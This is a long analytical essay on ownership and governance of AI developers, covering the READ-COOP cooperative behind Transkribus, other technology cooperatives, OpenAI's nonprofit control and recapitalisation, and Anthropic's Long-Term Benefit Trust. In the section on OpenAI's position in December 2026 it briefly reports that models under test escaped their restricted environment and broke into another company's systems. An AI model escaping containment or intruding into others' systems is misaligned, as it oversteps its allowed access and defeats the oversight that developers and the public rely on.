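READ-COOP runs Transkribus, which turns images of historical documents, including handwritten ones, into searchable text. Two EU-funded projects, worth €10.6m in total, developed the technology between 2013 and 2019. Günter Mühlberger of the University of Innsbruck led the second project and had suggested a cooperative in its grant application. Advisers on university spin-outs were less keen, because they usually set up limited companies in which the university holds shares. In July 2019, as the grant ended, 12 founding members, including the University of Innsbruck and the computer vision company Naver Labs Europe, set up READ-COOP as a European Cooperative Society.

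Institutions and individuals can join READ-COOP if the board approves them. The cooperative's *Become a member & co-owner of Transkribus* lists the price of a share as €250. An individual buys one share and gets one vote. An institution buys at least four shares and gets one vote for every four, up to five votes for €5,000. Each member also pays an annual fee of 25% of the price of their shares. Members receive a 10% discount but no profits, and they can get the price of their shares back if they leave.

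Each vote therefore costs an institution four times as much as it costs an individual, but only institutions can buy more than one. This is hard to reconcile with the EU regulation, which allows extra votes for using a cooperative more but, in most industries, not for contributing more capital. However, institutions with more shares may also use the cooperative more, and the limit of five votes prevents any one of them from dominating.

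*The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes READ-COOP's first five years. By October 2024 the cooperative had 227 members in 30 countries, and Transkribus had 235,000 registered accounts and had processed 90 million images. A conference poster, *READ-COOP and Transkribus*, reports 237 members in 35 countries two months later, and more than 100 million pages processed. The 2025 annual meeting recorded 255 members. According to READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*, it still reinvests all its profits.

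The cooperative's members have provided very little of its funding. Individuals made up 45% of the membership in October 2024 and owned 10% of the shares. If each individual member held one share, all members together had contributed about €255,000, around a fortieth of the original grants. Most of the income comes from selling credits and subscriptions to users and from large transcription contracts. This income supported 36 staff, equivalent to about 21 full-time jobs.

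Terras and colleagues drew on board minutes, meeting records and usage data, and surveyed members in autumn 2023. Of the 34 who replied, 32 said membership made them feel engaged, and half thought a cooperative structure made technology providers more responsible. Seven had joined for the discount, while only three mentioned influencing the cooperative's direction.

The survey mostly reached enthusiasts. More than half of respondents had joined in the first 18 months, and 84% had attended a monthly members' meeting, although only about a quarter of all members attend a typical one. Seven of the nine authors sat on READ-COOP's board. Attendance records, which are better evidence, show that 62% of members took part in the 2020 annual meeting, in person or by proxy, but only 29% did in 2025. Even 29% is high for a cooperative, since earlier research found that 95% or more of members tend to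 stay out of governance.

Thibault Clérice, who helps develop a competing tool, reviewed the first version of the paper and rejected it. He objected that Transkribus might have succeeded because it was first on the market and because each new user makes it more useful to others. He was right that the evidence could not separate these causes, and a conventional company with the same grants and head start might have done as well. Trebor Scholz, a leading advocate of cooperative technology, also reviewed the paper. He called READ-COOP successful but "an aberration" that could not serve as a blueprint for other cooperatives. Scholz approved the revised paper, which includes a warning that READ-COOP may be an outlier.

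Clérice also questioned how far READ-COOP differs from OpenAI, since it improves its models with users' work and sells access to them without publishing the weights. Terras and colleagues reply that users consent to this, that anyone can become a member and vote on the policy, and that publishing the models would let large AI companies copy them. This is a reasonable commercial defence, but withholding the models also means that a user who trains one on Transkribus cannot take it elsewhere. *The cooperative governance of artificial intelligence* (2025) analyses the models as a cultural commons, although people can use them only through READ-COOP.

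Terras and colleagues say that nobody could buy out READ-COOP because every co-owner would have to agree. Under the EU regulation, however, a cooperative can change its statutes (its basic rules) with two thirds of the votes cast, provided that at least half the members take part. If too few attend, a second meeting can decide with any number present. Members at the 2025 meeting held 40.6% of the votes. With the same turnout at a second meeting, two thirds of those votes, or about 27% of the total, could change the statutes, unless Austrian law or the statutes themselves require more. The refund rule may be a better safeguard, because members have little to gain from a sale as long as they can get back only what they paid for their shares.

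### Health data, local models and shared servers

Terras and colleagues searched for a year without finding another cooperative that develops and hosts its own AI for others to use. Some other cooperatives have built parts of what an AI developer needs.

MIDATA, a data cooperative that Swiss researchers founded in 2015, built a platform on which people store their health data and choose which research projects may use it. One early project used an app to collect symptoms from people with pollen allergies. Such data could train medical AI, but MIDATA's own product is a way for people to control their data. Few data cooperatives have got as far as MIDATA. Andi (2026), in *The Other AI*, blames privacy rules, technical problems and a lack of capital, and adds that most people find it easier to exchange their data for free services.

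Andi belongs to Hypha, a Canadian technology cooperative. Its RooLLM project explores AI that runs on an organisation's own machines, so that staff do not have to send private information to ChatGPT or Claude. Andi presents RooLLM as a step towards products based on models whose weights other developers have published. Hypha did not train a language model from scratch for the project, and Andi says that READ-COOP is unusual among cooperatives in having developed its own models. Hypha has also made a prototype tool that helps founders of cooperatives write their bylaws.

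Hostsharing, a German cooperative, has hosted its members' websites on servers they own together since the early 2000s. Hosting websites takes far less computing power than training a large model, and Andi discusses cooperative data centres for AI only as a possibility. Andi suggests rural electricity in the United States as a precedent. For-profit companies there saw little return in building lines to remote farms. A 1936 federal law helped communities build their own, and by 2023 there were 831 electricity distribution cooperatives serving 42 million people. Those cooperatives needed public money to start, as READ-COOP did.

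### What went wrong at The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing business in New York, is a useful case because it tried to build expensive software under shared ownership. It was not an AI developer, although it planned an AI-assisted version of its app. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) draws on 16 interviews with drivers, founders, staff and others who knew the business, and on observation of its meetings and online discussions.

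The cooperative launched publicly in 2021 to compete with Uber and Lyft. In 2022 its revenue reached $6.1m and its drivers completed 165,000 trips. It had raised $300,000 from foundations and $1.6m through crowdfunding, and it spent $600,000 on its app that year. But the app could not handle shared rides or prove that a driver had finished certain jobs, which allowed the brokers who supplied those jobs to withhold payment.

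Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned $20 to $40. The drivers wanted to protect their pay and limit spending on technology, and the engineers expected market rates. One driver calculated that by December 2023 the app cost almost $50,000 a month, about all the revenue left after paying drivers. Nine members of the operations and platform team signed a resignation letter in 2022, and a second letter followed in 2023. Erik Forman, a co-founder who led the app's development, left the board that October.

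The cooperative then stopped using its own app. Forman and the engineers kept improving it through a new company and offered it to drivers' cooperatives in other cities. The New York cooperative had publicised 12,000 recruits, but by the summer of 2024 it had fewer than 50 full-time drivers. These drivers worked as subcontractors on a public transport programme for disabled people, using another company's software.

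Tortorici compares this split to a blown head gasket, the failure of a seal between two parts of an engine. The comparison fits, but the interviews also suggest that thin profit margins, poorly drafted bylaws and inexperienced management contributed. A conventional startup with $1.9m might have failed against Uber too. But shared ownership made the shortage of money harder to manage, because the people who had to approve the spending were also those whose pay it threatened.

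The cooperative has since recovered somewhat. Tortorici (2026) reports in the lecture slides *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale* that the cooperative has a new board and has just launched a new platform. The slides also present an international survey that identified 27 active cooperatives running online platforms. Fourteen had raised no more than $100,000 since they were founded, and only three had raised more than $1m. Access to finance was their biggest difficulty.

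### Would members be more careful than shareholders?

Members who use an AI system have good reason to oppose high prices, misuse of their data and unreliable results, while shareholders may profit from the first two. READ-COOP discusses price changes with its members before making them, and members can question the developers directly. Eight of the 34 survey respondents still complained about costs, but members have a way to object that ordinary customers lack.

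Most Transkribus users are customers rather than members of the cooperative. Even if every institutional member filled all 15 of its user seats, members would hold less than 1% of the accounts. Other users can join, but a student with a small project has little reason to pay €312.50 in the first year for one vote among hundreds. The cooperative therefore protects a small group of committed users from exploitation, although others also benefit when members secure a better service.

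People who do not use the system have even less influence. READ-COOP, for example, received a Gates Foundation grant to transcribe Nigerian healthcare records. Patients could suffer if the software misread a diagnosis or exposed their data, but being named in a record does not make them members. There is no sign that the project harmed anyone. Patients' safety depends on privacy law, the funder and the judgment of READ-COOP's staff, much as it would at a conventional company.

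In the earlier example, a $1bn delay avoided $2.5bn of expected harm, of which the developer itself bore 2%. If the users owned the developer and also suffered a fraction *m* of the harm directly, they would gain from the delay when (0.02 + *m*) × $2.5bn was greater than $1bn. User ownership would therefore make a difference if *m* were above 38%.

A specialised tool could easily meet that condition. If Transkribus misreads a medieval charter, most of the damage falls on the archive or historian who relied on it. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would harm people everywhere. If that harm fell evenly on everyone alive, the cooperative would need more than three billion members before their own interests favoured the delay. User ownership is therefore a good remedy for harm to users, but not for the catastrophic risks that worry many AI researchers.

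Members may also care about other people. Universities, libraries and archives own 56% of READ-COOP's shares, and many of them have public duties. The International Cooperative Alliance includes concern for the community among its principles, but the EU regulation omits it from its own list and says that a cooperative should conduct its activities for its members' mutual benefit.

### Collective decisions and the cost of frontier AI

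Scholz and Tortorici argue that a handful of companies dominate AI through their computing power, data, staff and capital. They blame this dominance for invasions of privacy, low-paid work, environmental damage and bias in areas such as hiring and policing. They think democratic ownership could make the technology more accountable.

Henry Hansmann's theory of ownership helps show where that might work. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), he argued that a business tends to end up with the owners who keep its total costs lowest. Customers or workers who don't own the business have to rely on contracts, which a dominant company can exploit. Ownership has costs too, because owners must supervise managers, bear risk and make decisions together. Collective decisions are easiest when the owners want the same thing. Investors mostly want a higher return, and farmers who sell the same crop mostly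 want a better price for it. Owners with different interests spend more time arguing, and a majority may vote for policies that benefit it at the minority's expense.

The dominance that Scholz and Tortorici describe makes it worse to be only a customer, so Hansmann's theory gives their proposal some support. It also predicts that cooperatives will do best where members depend heavily on a service and agree about what it should do. READ-COOP fits well, since nearly all its members want accurate transcriptions at a reasonable price. In the Drivers Cooperative, by contrast, engineers and drivers had opposing interests in how it spent its money. A general-purpose AI model would be even harder to govern, because its users, who include programmers, hospitals, schools, artists and armies, would disagree about which requests it should refuse and which abilities to improve first.

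Capital is an even bigger obstacle to building frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1bn. That is more than 500 times what The Drivers Cooperative raised from foundations and crowdfunding. At READ-COOP's price of €250 a share, a cooperative would have to sell four million shares to raise €1bn. The EU regulation lets cooperatives issue non-voting securities, so outside investors could in theory provide the money without taking control. But those investors could not buy the cooperative or elect its board, and they might get a better return elsewhere.

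Large existing cooperatives are a more plausible source of funding. In his review of the READ-COOP paper, Scholz pointed out that some cooperative banks have billions in annual revenue, but that many such businesses are cooperatives in name only. Scholz and Tortorici acknowledge that cooperative AI labs would need public infrastructure and serious backing. A government that provided most of the funding could have more influence than the members.

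Scholz and Tortorici are encouraged by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose openly released models helped cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by $589bn, but they say that DeepSeek itself relies on vast computing power. Its example is more useful to cooperatives that want to adapt a published model than to those that want to train a frontier model. READ-COOP has already adapted one, basing its newest text-recognition engine on TrOCR, which Microsoft researchers released. READ-COOP's members can influence how it develops and sells that engine, but they had no vote on how Microsoft trained or tested TrOCR.

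## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

No cooperative has come close to raising enough money to train a frontier model. OpenAI has done so by selling investors a share of the profits while a nonprofit keeps the power to choose the directors. This gives the nonprofit considerable formal power, but when its directors used it to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, they had to reinstate him within five days.

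### How a nonprofit can control a company

The non-distribution constraint applies to a nonprofit but not to a company it controls. A charity can therefore set up a company, let investors share in the company's profits, and spend its own share on its charitable purpose. To keep control, the charity needs the right to choose who runs the company.

A nonprofit can control a company by owning most of its stock, or a special class of stock that elects the directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with just over a quarter of the shares, because those shares carry about three quarters of the votes. A nonprofit can also manage a limited liability company (LLC), an American form in which the owners' contract, called the operating agreement, sets out who runs the business and for what purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit managed an LLC until 2025 and now relies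 on special shares.

The nonprofit's directors must use their control for the charity's purpose. They have wide latitude in deciding how because, as Foley & Lardner (2024) explain, Delaware courts measure the directors' duties by standards developed for business.

OpenAI has had three structures, and proposed another that it gave up:

| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | PBC, October 2025 |
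|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The mission | The mission, ahead of investors | A public benefit balanced with returns | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Who chooses directors | The existing board | The nonprofit, which manages the company | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
| Who receives profits | Nobody who controls it | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | Shareholders, without a cap | Shareholders, without a cap; the nonprofit began with 26% |
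| How hard to change | Charity law binds the assets | Needs the nonprofit's agreement, within charity law | Board and a majority of voting shares | Major changes need the nonprofit's consent and notice to attorneys general |

### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI registered in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonstock corporation, so nobody could buy shares in it. Its articles commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

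In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models. The nonprofit kept control, and the subsidiary's operating agreement still put the mission first. The main change was that investors and staff could now receive profits, up to a limit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower limits for later ones.

Suppose one of those first investors put in $10m and was entitled to 1% of everything the company paid out. That investor's returns would be capped at $1bn.

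| Total paid out by the company | Investor's 1% without a cap | Investor receives | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $200m | $200m | Nothing |
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | Nothing |
| $500bn | $5bn | $1bn | $4bn |

This investor would have wanted growth as much as any other shareholder until the company had paid out $100bn. The cap did little to make OpenAI more cautious in its early years, but it would have given the public most of the profits if OpenAI had become enormously successful. OpenAI also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to the company's technology. That meant AGI could be kept off the market permanently, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

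### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In early November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: three co-founders who worked at OpenAI (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three people who did not work there (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press article about the crisis. Microsoft had committed about $13bn but had no board seat or vote.

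On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting beforehand. The four also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company.

The directors gave no details at the time, but Toner gave some in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and described a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, had concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern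 about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode therefore tested whether the nonprofit could remove a chief executive it no longer trusted, and was not simply a contest between safety and profit.

Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

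The employees had money at stake. They owned a share of OpenAI's future profits, and the dismissal put in doubt a pending sale that would let them turn some of that share into cash. At the sale's $80bn valuation, a stake worth $1m the year before would be worth about $2.8m. But those who signed the letter accused the directors of being unfit to oversee the company, and many may have signed because they believed it.

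Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. If the directors had held out, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company while its former staff built similar models for a conventional company. Something close to this happened at Inflection AI four months later.

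The directors also weakened their position by not giving staff or investors a convincing explanation. A board with a documented case and a successor whom the staff respected might have won. A nonprofit board could still restrain its company on smaller decisions, since few engineers would resign over a one-month delay to a model. But the right to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use if most of the staff are willing to leave too and have somewhere to go.

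### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business on its own. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted more freedom to raise money. Investors also had leverage. SoftBank, a Japanese company that led a $40bn funding round the following spring, could cut the round to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

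The nonprofit would have kept shares reportedly worth about $30bn. That sum was 19% of OpenAI's valuation in October 2024 but only 9% of the valuation it was seeking by January. The shares would have given the nonprofit no special power over the directors.

Not For Private Gain, whose members include former OpenAI employees, argued that money could not make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, so a nonprofit that traded its influence over the technology for a large charitable budget would be abandoning its purpose. The strength of this argument depends on how useful the control was, which the events of 2023 gave reason to doubt. But imperfect control can still be worth keeping, and the nonprofit would have had great difficulty regaining it.

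The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, also objected. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a letter to California's attorney general later that month, OpenAI (2025) described this as the nonprofit board's decision, made after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

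A further motive may have been to protect OpenAI from a takeover. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4bn bid for the nonprofit's assets. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it to resist unwanted bids. Not For Private Gain points out that, if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, these rights mostly protect the directors themselves from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

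### What the attorneys general required

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that replaced its old profit rights with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had spent a year reviewing the change and had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not object, and quotes parts of the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

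The Foundation's Class N shares give its board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

Fortune (2026) describes the Foundation as having ceded 74% of its control, but that figure is the percentage of shares that others own. Those shareholders do have one power over the board. Under the certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Because the Foundation holds 26%, about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote together to reach two thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

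Under the safety clause that the California Department of Justice describes, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. In the earlier example, a delay cost stockholders $1bn and avoided $2.5bn of expected harm. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $1bn. They would still count the public's loss from getting a useful product late, and if they valued that loss at more than $2.5bn, they could release the model at once.

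The clause is open to interpretation. A director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, which would bring the stockholders' financial interests back into the decision. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security issues". Releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon surely counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not.

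Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its annual tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version did not mention safety. Critics have accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI describes itself, but directors' duties come from the certificates of incorporation. California's terms left the nonprofit's legal mission unchanged and added the safety clause to the PBC's certificate.

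### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the PBC develops and releases models. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Under the 2025 terms, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

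The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is stronger than the right to dismiss directors, because the committee can stop a single model without starting a dispute over who runs the company. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

Outsiders cannot judge how far the committee's authority reaches, because OpenAI has not published two documents that the memorandum refers to, a resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC. The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation could fix this itself under the 2025 terms, which entitle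 it to the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the Foundation and the PBC disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

### How permanent the terms are

The memorandum leaves it to the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material weakening of the Class N rights. This requirement does not give the state a veto, so if Bonta or a successor thought that a change betrayed the charity's purpose, the state would have to go to court.

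The memorandum is harder to escape because both sides must agree in writing to end it, but it contains no promise that the Foundation will keep control for ever. OpenAI's mission lock depends on the Foundation's directors continuing to want it, under the supervision of two elected officials, whereas a community interest company's members cannot vote away its asset lock.

The terms also left out some earlier protections. The Foundation no longer has a right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. In its charter of principles, which is separate from its certificate, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. The PBC must publish those principles, and under Delaware's terms it is to use them in carrying out the mission. But the promise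 is not in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

### A charity whose wealth depends on the company

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130bn in October 2025, based on a valuation of $500bn for the whole company. Before then, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2%, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Whether it gained by exchanging these for the larger stake depends on how successful OpenAI becomes.

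Suppose the old caps would have limited everyone else to $1tn in total (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the caps), and that the nonprofit's stake stays at 26% under the new terms. If the company eventually paid out $500bn, the nonprofit would receive $130bn, compared with about $10bn under the old terms. If the company paid out $5tn, the nonprofit would receive $1.3tn instead of $4tn. The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit if total payouts stay below roughly $1.35tn, and worse if they exceed it.

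It also leaves out the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years (about 16.6% a year). OpenAI says the extra equity would be "significant" but has not disclosed the amount.

Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. But a few months' delay matters little over 15 years unless a rival takes the market in the meantime, so the Foundation's ordinary stake is probably a stronger incentive to favour speed. That stake was worth close to $200bn by September 2026. A safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $10bn. In March, it had said it planned to spend at least $1bn over the following year.

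A serious accident would also reduce the value of the stake, so the Foundation has some financial reason to be careful. But like any shareholder, it has a financial reason to prevent only the harm that OpenAI would have to pay for. The safety clause should help, because it bars the PBC's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, and the Foundation is a stockholder. A director might still be tempted to treat the Foundation's wealth as part of the mission, since that wealth pays for medical research and other good causes.

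### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission, but as PBC directors they must balance it against stockholders' returns, except on safety and security. The Foundation's main power is to replace the PBC's directors, and people who sit on both boards are unlikely to remove themselves for neglecting the mission. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

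Weissman's claim goes too far, given what the board attempted in 2023 and the delays that Kolter later described. The objection to overlapping boards is stronger. OpenAI replies that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. Toner's testimony gives this reply some support, because a board cannot oversee a major product that it learns of from social media. But Kolter receives the PBC board's information as an observer, with no vote on that board and no duty to the PBC's stockholders. The Foundation could get most of the benefit of overlap by making more of its directors observers.

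The 2025 terms required one more such director within a year. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment met the requirement, and he is well qualified to challenge the company's technical judgments, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

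A change to OpenAI's bylaws in October 2025 reduced the power of Foundation-only directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), citing the analysis of David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, reports that dismissing the chief executive now requires two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. If the PBC's board consists of the nine shared directors, eight are not employees and six of them would have to agree. A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors is also six, but it could have included the two Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano. They no longer have a vote on dismissal, although the Foundation can still replace the PBC's directors.

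The new rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted against him, but it makes a similar removal harder with a larger board.

Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20bn contract about two months after the 2025 agreement. Owning shares does not show that any of them influenced the contract, but it does mean that the Foundation relies on some directors who have duties to OpenAI's investors and money in its suppliers.

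### The position in December 2026

Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in early September 2026, just before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on 13 and potentially noncompliant on three: the safety clause, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's board. The "presumably compliant" ratings involve a lot of assumption, because OpenAI publishes little about how the arrangements work. The group opposed the restructuring, so its favourable ratings are more persuasive than its unfavourable ones.

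Its doubts about the safety clause came mainly from an incident in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its testing practices, making claims that a conventional company could also face. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

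OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported a confidential filing in June. Later that month, The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported that advisers were recommending a delay until 2027, partly because technology shares were volatile and Altman would not accept a valuation below $1tn. By December OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was also trying to raise up to $20bn privately at a valuation of $1.25tn, having lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected.

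Selling $20bn of new shares at about that valuation would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake only slightly and would leave its Class N rights intact. A listing would not have to end those rights either, since companies often go public with one class of shares that controls the board. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the PBC's certificate, and it has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. If new investors refused to buy unless those powers ended, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to agree, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the board of the company selling the shares.

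## Control by a trust: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial interest in the company, unlike OpenAI's foundation, which has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. The trust elects directors to Anthropic's board through a single share, which pays no dividends and which the trustees cannot sell.

The founders have special powers too, through a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Anthropic issued it to them just before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026. In a dispute over safety, the founders would probably have the advantage, because they run the company and the trust can freely choose only three of the company's seven directors.

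### Purpose trusts, golden shares and steward ownership

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as the children of someone who has died. Those people can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must have the power to enforce it. Delaware law permits purpose trusts and lets the trust's founding document name who can enforce it.

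A golden share is a single share that carries a veto or a special vote, no matter how many other shares the company issues. Governments often kept one when they privatised defence or energy companies, so they could block a foreign takeover.

Under steward ownership, control of a company stays with people or bodies who cannot turn that control into money. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a separate trust company has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust and the other 98% to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes.

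Anthropic's arrangement combines elements of all three. The trust is a purpose trust, its share works like a golden share, and the trustees cannot sell their control. Unlike Bosch and Patagonia, though, Anthropic had to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors. Its profits belong to its stockholders, while most of the dividends from the other two companies go to good causes.

### The 2023 design

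Anthropic first wrote the idea into investment documents in 2021, as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it as a trust.

Anthropic's economic argument for the trust was that customers and employees can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors consider harm to the public but does not make them accountable to the people harmed. Anthropic described the trust as a different kind of stockholder, one that would eventually choose a majority of the directors.

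Anthropic expected the trust to concentrate on rare decisions with extreme consequences and not to interfere in everyday business. For example, the trust would make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the trust's power was to grow. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic thought that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

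The trust reached that point early. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, recounts that on 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. The other three, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, led nonprofits. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the final decision.

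Later trustees have mostly come from government, law and economics. Anthropic presented Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank, as an expert on national security. It valued Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his experience of law and international affairs, although it said he had also helped to lead a California working group on frontier AI. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, it emphasised his work during the 2008 financial crisis. Christiano is no longer a trustee and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

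In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be enough for some of its work, since trustees choose directors and do not have to test models themselves. But they have to recognise when those directors have misjudged a technical risk, and a trustee whose expertise is in economics may find that hard.

The trustees' financial independence is the strongest feature of the design. A safety decision that lowered OpenAI's value would cost its foundation money, whereas a similar fall at Anthropic would cost the trustees nothing. But the trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances stockholders' returns against its mission and the interests of those it affects, while the OpenAI Foundation's directors need only serve the mission.

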